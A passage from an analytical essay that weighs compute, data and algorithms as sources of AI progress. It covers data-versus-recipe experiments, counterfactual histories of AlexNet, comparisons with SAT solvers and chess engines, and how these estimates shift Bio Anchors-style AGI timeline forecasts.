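All the models in the MIT scaling experiments learned from the same collection of web text, so those experiments could not measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that better data produced most of the progress that the statistical estimates attribute to algorithms, at least in recent years. Millidge points out that the language model Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training method as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and attributes this almost entirely to its training data. Developers had moved from barely filtered web pages to text written or generated to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Two companies that sell such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenues of around $1 billion.

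Millidge presents this as a judgment from experience, without detailed evidence. The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 is weak evidence by itself, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so some of the difference comes from scale. Spending on data shows that laboratories value it, but doesn't measure the compute-equivalent gain. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI gives a clearer example. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. However, that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

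Millidge also proposed a direct test: train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026, two researchers published such a test. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has about nine billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

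With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data improved results as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times. The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data with about a third of that budget. A model that adds one number for the recipe and another for the data accounted for 88% of the variance in the scores, and they conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. Each combination had only one run, so the other 12% includes random variation as well as real interactions.

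Near-additivity in test points does not mean that the compute gains multiply. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas 12.0 × 3.7 is 44. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, new recipes add only a factor of 1.25 once the data is new. A Shapley calculation on logarithms then gives data

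½ × [ln 12.0 + ln(15/3.7)] / ln 15 ≈ 72%

of the joint gain and recipes 28%. Data comes out well ahead under either order of adding them.

### Whether the gain from data lasts

The paper on the grid experiment lists several reasons not to apply its result to the largest models. Many advances in model design keep huge training runs stable or fit them into memory, which helps small runs little. Some, such as the attention variant in Llama 3, make a trained model more efficient to run, a benefit that a count of training compute does not include. Better data, on the other hand, may help a large model less, because it has enough capacity to learn what matters from a messy collection.

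*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides direct evidence for this last concern. It compares models trained on a random sample of 670 million tokens of web text with models trained on five filtered versions of that sample. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the raw sample. Ranked by the lowest loss reached with a given amount of compute, the raw sample went from worst to best as compute rose.

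Filtering also makes a dataset smaller, which explains part of the result. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so a model had to train on the same text many more times. But large models also learned something from very poor text. Adding documents with their words in random order improved a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, although they hurt the smallest model.

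Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text may overtake training on text selected by a standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP. Current large training runs use about 10^26 FLOP, roughly ten thousand times less. Filtering should therefore still help today's developers, though perhaps by less than 12.0. The forecast is uncertain because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

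### Weighing the two accounts

The MIT experiments point to two scale-dependent changes and the grid experiments point to data, but much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what they varied. The grid begins in 2019, after the switch to transformers, so it leaves out the largest item in the MIT reconstruction. The MIT group used the same training text throughout.

The two studies also used different measures. The MIT group used the loss on held-out web text, which suits comparisons between designs but not between datasets, since a model is best at predicting the kind of text it was trained on. The grid used test scores, which depend heavily on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, computer code and patents, scored much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile's extra material probably helps little with everyday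 multiple-choice questions in English, and a programming test might have reversed the order. Because the measures differ, the 12-fold gain cannot simply account for the 6.5-fold gap between the MIT total and the estimate of 22,000, which came from losses on fixed texts.

Tuning is a weakness of both experiments. In the grid, OLMo 2 used learning rates that its developers had published for small models, while the other recipes used rates from a formula the experimenters had fitted. This could exaggerate the advantage of OLMo 2, the newest recipe. An old recipe with a carefully chosen modern learning rate may also perform better than its inventors could have managed, which would understate progress.

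The experiments agree fairly well where they overlap. Their best-supported finding is that improvements to the transformer and its training since 2017 saved little compute in small models. They reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.33 in the MIT comparison, 1.8 to 3.5 in the tests by Sanderson and colleagues, and 3.7 in the grid. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar picture, but its estimates are guesses. It splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient programs and 8 for better data.

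Neither account explains everything. At 10 times a year, the rate Ho considers most likely, efficiency would have improved a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Ho notes in the review for Epoch AI that the two models don't look different enough for that. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before the review appeared without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. These experiments cover only the initial training on text, but much of the recent improvement took place in reinforcement learning and other later training.

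### What carries over to images

The dependence on the baseline applies fully to image models, because it follows from the arithmetic of curves with different slopes, but it affects the image estimates unequally. Hernandez and Brown trained every network to AlexNet's accuracy, so their 44-fold gain describes small training runs and cannot include any advantage that appears only in large ones. The equation behind Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for images covers networks with very different amounts of compute. If some designs gain more at larger scales, part of that gain ends up in the equation's year term, which is meant to measure new ideas. This may be one reason the equation implies faster progress than the 16-month doubling time Hernandez and Brown found.

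The 88% figure does not apply to image models. The choice among good modern image designs seems to change the compute needed by a factor of four at most, far less than 352. Nothing in the image results suggests that any single architecture change after AlexNet had an effect comparable to replacing LSTMs in text. The move from Fisher vectors to AlexNet might have had such an effect, but nobody has measured scaling curves for both.

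Millidge's argument applies only to image networks trained on datasets other than AlexNet's, and the warning about filtering probably applies to those networks too. Mohri and colleagues cite work on models that combine images and text in which the best data filter became less strict as compute grew.

Image models also have a rough counterpart to Chinchilla's rule. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) describes a method for choosing a vision transformer's width, depth and other dimensions to suit a given amount of compute. A network shaped this way clearly outperformed a standard one with equal compute, and small departures from the best width noticeably lowered accuracy. *Scaling Vision Transformers* likewise reports that training longer without enlarging the network wastes compute, but that this may not hold for other kinds of image network. The size of any similar correction for AlexNet's convolutional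 successors is therefore unknown.

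## Counterfactual histories of the breakthrough

Measurements that start with AlexNet test the compute-bottleneck thesis only indirectly. A more direct test requires asking what would have happened if researchers had lacked one of AlexNet's ingredients or had gotten it earlier.

### When every input is necessary

Courts often use the but-for test to decide whether an act caused a harm. It asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. For a technical advance, the test compares performance with every input present, v(all), to performance with one input missing. The but-for share of input i is

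[v(all) − v(all without i)] / [v(all) − v(none)].

These shares need not add up to 100%. In the earlier invented example, new compute and new algorithms together raise a score from 20 to 60, a gain of 40 points. Removing the new compute lowers the score by 35 points and removing the new algorithms lowers it by 30, so their shares are 88% and 75%. The sum exceeds 100% because both shares include the points that require both inputs. If nothing works until compute, data and algorithms are all present, each has a share of 100%. Two people can then both be right when one says that AlexNet was impossible without GPUs and the other says that it was impossible without ImageNet.

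The shares can also sum to less than one. If either of two inputs would have been enough on its own, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a share of zero.

The answer also depends on what replaces the missing input. "Without ImageNet" can mean with no labeled photographs at all or with the next-best collection. The date matters too, since a result that was out of reach in 2012 might have come in 2015. The most useful way to test the compute-bottleneck thesis is to estimate how long the lack of an input would have delayed the breakthrough.

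### Old and new SAT solvers on old and new machines

Researchers in a few other fields have run such a test. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared three programs released between 1996 and 2003 with three released between 2016 and 2019. They ran all six on a PC from 1999 and a server from 2019, giving each program 15 minutes to solve each of 200 logical formulas. The table shows how many formulas were solved by at least one of the three programs in a group.

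| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old programs | 87 | 124 |
| New programs | 124 | 198 |

The total gain is 111 formulas. Either improvement alone adds 37, or 33% of the gain. Removing either one when both are present loses 74, so each has a but-for share of 67%. Each has a Shapley value of 50% of the gain, and all three percentages correctly describe the same four numbers.

The tie between hardware and algorithms depends on pooling the programs. If we instead add up what each program solved separately, the Shapley value gives algorithms 55% of the credit. New hardware also helped some programs much more than others. Among the old programs, siege went from solving 37 formulas to 93, while Grasp went only from 73 to 76. MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most formulas on the new machine but the fewest of the three new programs on the old one. Fichte and colleagues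 suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

The field also had a change of method somewhat like the one from Fisher vectors to AlexNet. Around 2000, programs that learn a new rule from each dead end replaced programs that only back up and try again. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written programs of both kinds in a uniform style. On the 1999 machine, his rule-learning program solved 31 formulas and the better of his two backtracking programs solved 15. On the 2019 machine, they solved 98 and 20. Faster hardware thus increased the new method's lead from 16 formulas to 78.

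### Integer programming and chess

Linear programming finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints, and integer programming also requires some variables to be whole numbers. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured progress in both in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. The new programs would not run on the old machines, so this was not the full swap that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. To isolate hardware, the researchers ran an old program on a Pentium III and on a recent desktop computer, which was about 20 times faster. To isolate algorithms, they compared the best old and new programs on the recent computer. The new ones were about 9 times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at integer programming. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied 42% of the total speed-up for linear programming and 57% for integer programming.

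These factors cover only problems that the old programs could solve within a day. In the newest collection of integer problems, 149 of 240 remained unsolved by every old program, even on the modern machine. The new programs solved most of those 149 in under ten minutes. Faster hardware would have helped the old programs solve only a few of them, since only 14 problems took the old programs between 2 and 24 hours.

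According to Koch and colleagues, a problem typically first goes from unsolvable to solvable, almost always because of better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both speed it up, and once it is easy, nearly all further gains come from hardware. AlexNet's jump does not fit the first step well, because AlexNet used a family of methods that was over 20 years old, and its designers made it work partly by enlarging the network. The old integer programs had no comparable way to turn more compute into solutions.

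The size of the gain also depends on how unsolved problems are counted. If each one counts as taking the full time allowed, the speed-up is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. This may help explain why other measurements are so much higher. Hernandez and Brown cite a 21-year record in which integer programming doubled in speed every 13 months, while the 50-fold gain amounts to a doubling every three and a half years. The 21-year record also covers earlier decades, and its author headed a company that sells integer programming software.

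Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski in which hardware contributed about twice as much as software to historical progress in computer chess. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) identifies a third factor, software better suited to bigger computers, which corresponds to a scale-dependent improvement. He proposed two matches to measure it. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware and the new one gets only as much compute as it needs to win. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware and the old one gets as much compute as it needs. The first match measures how much the software improved at the old scale, and the second also includes the gain from adapting to larger machines.

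A reply, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), ran a partial version with two releases of Stockfish. The 2013 release needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 release. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over those years, and that much extra compute raised the 2013 release's rating by 189 points. The gap between the releases was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the developers' own tests. The post concludes that compute explains 30 to 50% of the progress.

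That conclusion comes from dividing the hardware gain by the software gap, but total progress includes both. Dividing by their sum puts compute's share at 189 / (379 + 189), or 33%, and at 23% with the larger gap. Measured in doublings of compute, hardware contributed three and software five, so hardware's share is 38%. The result holds only for very fast games and a period in which Stockfish improved quickly, so it does not contradict Adamczewski's figure for a longer history.

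The experimenter also tried a much older program, Rebel 6, but it lost all 1,000 games to a recent Stockfish, so the match could not measure how much weaker Rebel was. The same problem arises with AlexNet, because earlier methods never reached its accuracy.

The performance of a new program on an old machine is easier to measure. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Stockfish 8 would have a rating of about 3,000 with the compute of a 1997 PC, compared with 3,400 on modern hardware. The post estimates that Stockfish 8 would match the world champion Garry Kasparov on a 1994 PC, whereas IBM, with the software of 1997, needed a supercomputer to beat him that year.

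### How far these fields resemble deep learning

The equal split these comparisons suggest is not a general law of computing. Researchers choose to study fields with a long record of measurable progress, and such fields may have progressed unusually fast. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* summarizes a 2013 survey of six fields by Katja Grace, in which algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, but AI Impacts has low confidence in this range. Grace warned that the selection of fields probably made the figures optimistic.

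Broader samples show much more variety. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a study of 113 algorithm problems in which about half had improved minimally, while 30 to 43% had improved at least as fast as Moore's law. About half of such problems already have algorithms whose running time grows as slowly as possible with problem size. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49 to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power.

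Deep learning also differs from SAT solving in that a neural network does most of its computation during training, rather than when someone gives it a problem. An old machine running a trained network can therefore benefit from modern compute. One reader of Christiano's proposal gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while following only one line of play per move. Older programs could not play that well even on large clusters, but nobody could have trained KataGo's network on the hardware of their time. Christiano wanted to exclude such stored knowledge from the chess comparison, or at least to measure its effect.

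Another reader objected that chess programs improved through many small tricks, whereas AI might advance through breakthroughs. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances through the slow accumulation of little tricks. The image experiments support this for the years after AlexNet, but AlexNet applied an old method at a new scale, and SAT solving and chess have no equivalent of ImageNet. Those two fields show how strongly hardware and algorithms can depend on each other, but we can't use them to work out how much compute, data and algorithms each contributed to image recognition.

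### 2012 methods and data on older machines

The most reliable counterfactual is one in which researchers in 1998 or 2005 had ImageNet and knew everything in the AlexNet paper, because the same arithmetic produces nearly the same network on any machine with enough memory. Only the training time changes, and it equals 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP divided by the machine's speed.

The speeds for 1998 are Moravec's, counting one instruction as one operation. The Cray T3D, a supercomputer from 1993, had up to 2,048 processors running at 150 MHz, according to a talk by Koch and colleagues. Its speed below is calculated assuming one operation per processor per clock tick. The 2005 figures are based on the assumption that speeds doubled every one or two years after 1998. The last column is for a program that uses only a tenth of the machine's speed, less than the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu often assume for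 training runs.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time at full speed | Time at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Cray T3D, 1993 | 3.1 × 10^11 | 18 days | 6 months |
| Workstation, 1998 | 5 × 10^8 | 30 years | 300 years |
| Largest supercomputers, 1998 | 3 × 10^12 | 1.8 days | 18 days |
| Workstation, 2005, doubling every two years | 5.7 × 10^9 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Workstation, 2005, doubling every year | 6.4 × 10^10 | 12 weeks | 2.3 years |
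| Largest supercomputers, 2005, doubling every year | 3.8 × 10^14 | 20 minutes | 3.4 hours |

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs, at about 10^12 operations per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could have matched that speed by running at a third of their rated speed. Understanding AI argues that Yann LeCun could not have trained so large a network in the early 1990s because no chip was as powerful as a 2012 GPU. That is true of single chips, but the Cray figures suggest that a laboratory with months of exclusive use of one of the world's largest computers might have trained one.

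Memory would have been an obstacle. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at the usual precision, while each Cray processor had at most 64 megabytes, so the programmers would have had to split the network among processors, which slows training. The training images, uncompressed and at AlexNet's 256 by 256 pixels, fill about 250 gigabytes, nearly twice the memory of the whole machine.

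Developing AlexNet also took more than one training run. If it took the equivalent of 50 full runs, which is only a guess, the work would have occupied its two GPUs for nine months. One of the largest supercomputers of 1998, running at a tenth of its full speed, would have needed two and a half years for the same work. No institution would have given that much time to a method that most researchers had abandoned.

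Neural networks may have needed less compute than AlexNet used to beat the older methods. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the best of these methods reached a top-1 accuracy of 54.3% on the contest's 2010 images. By Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, a network with 2012 methods would reach that accuracy with about a ninth of AlexNet's compute. This would have taken over three years on a 1998 workstation at full speed, but between nine days and three and a half months on a 2005 one. The estimate extrapolates to runs smaller than AlexNet's, where the equation may not hold. But it suggests that several years before 2012, a patient researcher with the right methods and data could have shown that neural networks were better, even without a GPU.

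### 1990s methods with GPUs and ImageNet

In the reverse case, researchers in 2012 have GPUs and ImageNet but only the methods of the 1990s. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of that decade, apart from size. A document reader that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. It was too small to use unchanged, with only 60 weights for each of 1,000 image categories, so the question is how well an enlarged version would have performed.

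If the sixfold speed advantage of rectified linear units on a small network carried over to AlexNet, training it with the older units would have taken 33 days instead of five or six. Leaving out dropout as well would have halved that to about 16 days, because dropout doubles the number of iterations. Either run would have been feasible in 2012.

The old-style network's accuracy is harder to estimate. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%. Removing local response normalization would add 1.2 points and removing overlapping pooling 0.3, which gives 19.7% if the effects are additive. The runner-up had 26.2%, so the old-style network would still have won unless losing dropout and rectified linear units raised its error by another 6.5 points. Nobody has measured that increase, though AlexNet's designers considered both techniques important for a network that large.

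Results on other tasks make it plausible that 1990s methods would have come close to the older vision systems or beaten them. Plain backpropagation on GPUs set a record for handwritten digits in 2010, and in speech recognition the pretraining method that initially got the credit turned out to be nearly unnecessary. However, recognizing photographs is harder than recognizing digits.

The outcome also depends on how long researchers would have had to improve their methods. With GPUs and ImageNet, they might have found rectified units and dropout within a year or two, as they did in reality. Hernandez and Brown first thought of effective compute as what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a great deal of compute, but they dropped the idea because nobody can observe it. The nearest substitute they could think of was a very expensive experiment in which talented physicists and mathematicians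 who didn't know modern machine learning would work on its problems without access to its results. This would measure how quickly people with powerful machines discover the missing methods, which reruns of old networks can't show.

### 2012 methods and GPUs without ImageNet

If the next-best dataset had been Caltech 101, with about 9,000 images, AlexNet would almost certainly have failed. Caltech 101 has about 90 images per category, but the same number of images spread across the contest's 1,000 categories would give only nine each. Hestness and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer than 25 images per category did little better than guessing.

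A medium-sized dataset would probably not have been enough either. With 100 images per category, their power law raises AlexNet's top-5 error to

18.2% × (1,281,167 / 100,000)^0.488 ≈ 63%.

This estimate is rough because the exponent comes from a different type of network. Nobody has measured how much worse the Fisher-vector systems would have done with so few images, but they relied on hand-designed features and so had less to learn.

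Without ImageNet, the length of the delay would have depended on how soon someone else built a similar dataset. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, and her student Jia Deng calculated that labeling the images with the help of undergraduates would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cut this to two years. But the ImageNet contest used only about a tenth of the 14 million images. If labor is proportional to the number of images, the students could have labeled that part in about two years. A determined group could therefore have built a contest-sized dataset without Mechanical Turk, although it would still have needed the web and image search to find the photographs. The harder part was believing that such a dataset was worth building. Understanding AI recounts that a mentor told Li she had taken the idea too far.

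The measured evidence for deep learning as a whole comes from speech recognition, where deep networks beat mixture models on Switchboard in 2011 using recordings from the 1990s. Neural networks would therefore have had a major success by 2012 even without ImageNet, and the researchers and companies behind that success would have had good reason to try photographs next.

### Compute's part in finding algorithms

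All these cases treat the algorithms of a given year as fixed, but researchers find algorithms by running experiments, and the available compute limits how many they can run. At Bell Labs in the early 1990s, training one digit reader on 60,000 examples could take up to three weeks. At that rate, one machine could complete about 17 runs a year. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) proposed a way to predict a classifier's final performance without training it on the whole dataset, so that researchers could avoid wasting time on poor candidates. Laboratories with plenty of compute would have had less need for such a method.

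If half of the algorithmic progress between AlexNet and the vision transformer ViT-H/14 depended on cheap compute for experiments, compute would deserve half of the 44% credited to algorithms in addition to its own 44%, for a total of 66%. The one-half figure is hypothetical, and the real fraction is unknown, but evidence from language models suggests that it is well below one. Peter Barnett's 2025 study of the compute behind 36 algorithmic innovations estimated that half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. That limit is still thousands of times AlexNet's compute, so the study provides little evidence about what researchers could have found in the 1990s. Some of AlexNet's methods needed far less compute than that limit. Its designers measured the advantage of rectified linear units on a small network, and Karpathy's rerun showed that several modern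 techniques would have helped a network from 1989.

Hardware also affects which ideas look promising. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. As of 2020, for example, none of the leading solvers for mathematical programming used GPUs, because GPUs are best at dense arithmetic and these solvers work with data that is mostly zeros. Researchers have since found ways to use GPUs for linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Neural networks suited GPUs better, since backpropagation divides easily into the small parallel tasks that GPUs handle well.

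Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues more broadly that, over the long run, general methods that make use of growing compute beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. AlexNet's victory over hand-designed features fits this claim well. But the claim is about which algorithms win as compute grows, and it does not imply that algorithms matter little. The SAT results show on a small scale that algorithms matter, since 20 years of faster hardware did almost nothing for Knuth's backtracking program.

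The history of GPUs includes something close to the outside event that Whitfill recommended using to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 for scientific computing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not thinking specifically of neural networks. Hinton's group used it to train a speech network in 2009, and networks trained on GPUs set the digit record in 2010 and won the ImageNet contest in 2012. This is good evidence that affordable compute influenced when the breakthrough happened. But ImageNet, dropout and rectified linear units arrived in the same years, so the effect of compute can't be cleanly isolated. AlexNet's success also affected compute, by making GPUs the standard hardware for neural networks and greatly increasing spending on them.

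### What participants remember

Peter Norvig, a longtime research director at Google, said in a 2021 interview that computing power probably made the biggest difference. He called ImageNet "really important" and the changes in algorithms small (quoted in Liu 2024, *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*). Norvig recalled hearing Hinton speak at Berkeley around 1981 and building a neural network with other students. On its first real problem, the network ran for a night and another day without converging, and they gave up. With modern computers, he said, it would probably have converged in five seconds.

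Going from a day and a half to five seconds is a speed-up of about 26,000 times. This is plausible, because Karpathy measured a factor of 3,000 on a laptop and expected another factor of 100 from a GPU. But speed helps only if the network would eventually have converged. The students had written everything from scratch, and the paper that popularized backpropagation did not appear until 1986. If Norvig's date is right, a bug or an unsuitable training method could have stopped them as easily as a slow computer.

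A lack of compute could also lead people to abandon neural networks before they had learned much about them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI who had built a network of about 40 artificial neurons in 1951, later recalled concluding that larger networks were either a bad idea or would need thousands or millions of neurons, more than he could afford. He therefore could not test which was true.

Li describes AlexNet as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing first came together. This fits the but-for test, under which each input can be indispensable. Her recollections also show how weak the evidence for the value of large datasets was before AlexNet. After the 2011 contest brought almost no improvement, she wondered whether ImageNet had been a losing bet, which it had been if judged only by the algorithms then in use.

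Hinton's behavior in 2009 is better evidence than a later recollection, because he could not yet know how deep learning would turn out. The quality of his group's GPU-trained speech network surprised him. He told an audience of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused. Yet in his 2012 paper on speech recognition, he blamed the learning algorithms of the 1990s as well as the hardware.

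AlexNet used about eight million times as much training compute as LeCun's 1989 digit reader, but only 176 times as many images. This difference helps explain why compute stands out in people's memories, but how much an input grew is not a measure of how much progress depended on it.

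## What the decomposition changes in compute-based forecasts

The division of credit among compute, data and algorithms also affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Several well-known forecasts extrapolate the growth of effective compute to the amount their authors think AGI needs. Their dates therefore depend on an estimate of algorithmic progress. In the most influential forecast, that estimate came mainly from the experiments on AlexNet.

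### How such a forecast works

The method descends from Moravec's comparison of computers with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, states that in 1988 Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and that in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The best-known modern version is *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Moravec had asked how fast a computer must be to match the brain, whereas Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system.

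The forecast needs a starting amount of compute C₀, a required amount R, and three yearly growth factors: h for how much more compute a dollar buys, s for spending and a for algorithmic efficiency. If all three stay constant, the number of years until AGI is

T = log(R / C₀) / (log h + log s + log a).

Cotra made several guesses at R and took a weighted average. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied with how far ahead the system must learn to plan, from seconds to years. An extreme one counted all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. GPT-3, the largest model in 2020, had used about 10^23 FLOP, and the weighted average was about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

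Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023. In his version, AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up progress before AGI arrives. A central quantity is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess for this gap was a factor of 10,000. Without any help from AI, crossing it would take ten years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the model's original settings, and less than four at 10.7-fold growth. The growth rate therefore affects both the date of AGI and how long people have to prepare once AI starts to do a large share of the work.

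### The AlexNet measurement in Bio Anchors

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/16), or 1.68, each year. Cotra also used Katja Grace's survey of six fields, in which halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months, according to a summary by Paul Christiano.

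Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes Cotra's reasons for assuming slower progress than this. Image classification and linear programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers can optimize directly. Nobody had yet trained a system like AGI, so progress toward it would have to come through gains on other tasks. AGI might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra therefore reduced the rate to about 1.3 times a year, a halving time of 32 months. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and that some readers would reasonably raise the rate instead.

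Later data suggested about 3.0 times a year. Since growth factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the error:

- from 1.3 to 1.68 (Cotra's adjustment): ln(1.68 / 1.3) = 0.26, or 31%
- from 1.68 to 3.0 (the measurement): ln(3.0 / 1.68) = 0.58, or 69%

About a third of the error came from Cotra's adjustment and two thirds from the figure she started with. The adjustment was also hard to reconcile with its source, because Hernandez and Brown thought their estimate of a 44-fold gain was too low and had found much faster progress in translation.

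Hernandez and Brown measured something narrower than the forecast needed, so it is a little unfair to call the other two thirds a measurement error. Their figure excludes gains from better data and gains that appear only at large scale, while the figure of 3.0 includes some of both.

Alexander argues instead that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard ones. That is at best part of the explanation, because the tenfold variation in Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times arises mostly from their equation breaking down near its accuracy limit.

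### Expected and observed growth

Alexander's figures for what actually happened come from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute. Closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes

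ln(10^12) / ln(3.6) ≈ 22 years

at the expected rate and 12 years at the observed one.

The expected rate of 3.6 is probably a slip, since 3.6 is also the observed growth rate of physical compute. The separate factors that Alexander lists for Cotra multiply to only about 2.4. At that rate, closing the gap takes 32 years from 2020. That gives 2052, which fits Cotra's published median of about 2050. A rate of 3.6 would have given 2042.

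With an expected rate of 2.4 times a year, physical compute in Cotra's forecast grows about 1.85 times a year (2.4 / 1.3). The table shows the effect of correcting each input separately, assuming constant growth from 2020.

| Yearly growth of physical compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85× (Cotra) | 1.3× (Cotra) | 32 | 2052 |
| 1.85× | 1.68× (AlexNet, unadjusted) | 24 | 2044 |
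| 1.85× | 3.0× (later data) | 16 | 2036 |
| 3.6× (observed) | 1.3× | 18 | 2038 |
| 3.6× | 3.0× | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress and says Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices. But they ignored that training runs were getting longer, and the small errors in physical compute add up. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 56% of the error and physical compute for 44%. Correcting either estimate alone removes most of the delay.

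How many years each correction saves depends on their order, because they interact. In the table, undoing Cotra's adjustment saves seven years and replacing the AlexNet figure then saves eight. Replacing the AlexNet figure first, while keeping the adjustment in proportion, saves 13 years, and undoing the adjustment then saves only three. On average, the replacement saves about ten years and undoing the adjustment about five, which is close to the two-to-one split of the logarithms.

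Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030, where the original gave 2040 (or 2043, in Alexander's account). In Crox's published update of the model, faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034, although Alexander attributes the change to 2030 to Epoch AI's growth rates. Crox had also cut the compute required for AGI from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, judging that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a percentage Crox admits is hard to ground in evidence. The 2030 date is therefore weaker support for the growth rates than Alexander's account suggests.

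How much R matters also depends on the growth rate. If the estimate of R is off by a factor of 1,000, the forecast date moves by eight years at Cotra's growth rate of 2.4x per year, but by only three years at 10.7x. Alexander argues that the choice among Cotra's anchors hardly matters next to the growth rates. His argument is stronger in hindsight than it was in 2020, because faster growth makes the choice of anchor matter less.

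The figure of 3.0 is uncertain. Ho's best guess in the review for Epoch AI was that algorithms improve 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 2034 at a rate of 2 and in late 2027 at a rate of 10. At a rate of 50, it would have closed in 2025. AGI did not arrive then, so either algorithms improved more slowly than that over the whole period or the requirement is higher than the average of Cotra's guesses.

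*Bio Anchors* treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. The table supports his objection, because varying this one input from 1.3 to 3.0 moves the date by 16 years. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander describes as typical in 2026.

### If compute grows more slowly

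Adding the logarithms of h, s and a assumes that each could change without affecting the others. This assumption causes little error as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate, because a forecast that attributes growth to the wrong factor still projects the right total. How growth is divided among the factors matters once one of them slows down.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models such a case. It forecasts the time horizon, which the testing organization METR defines as the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

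In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, according to

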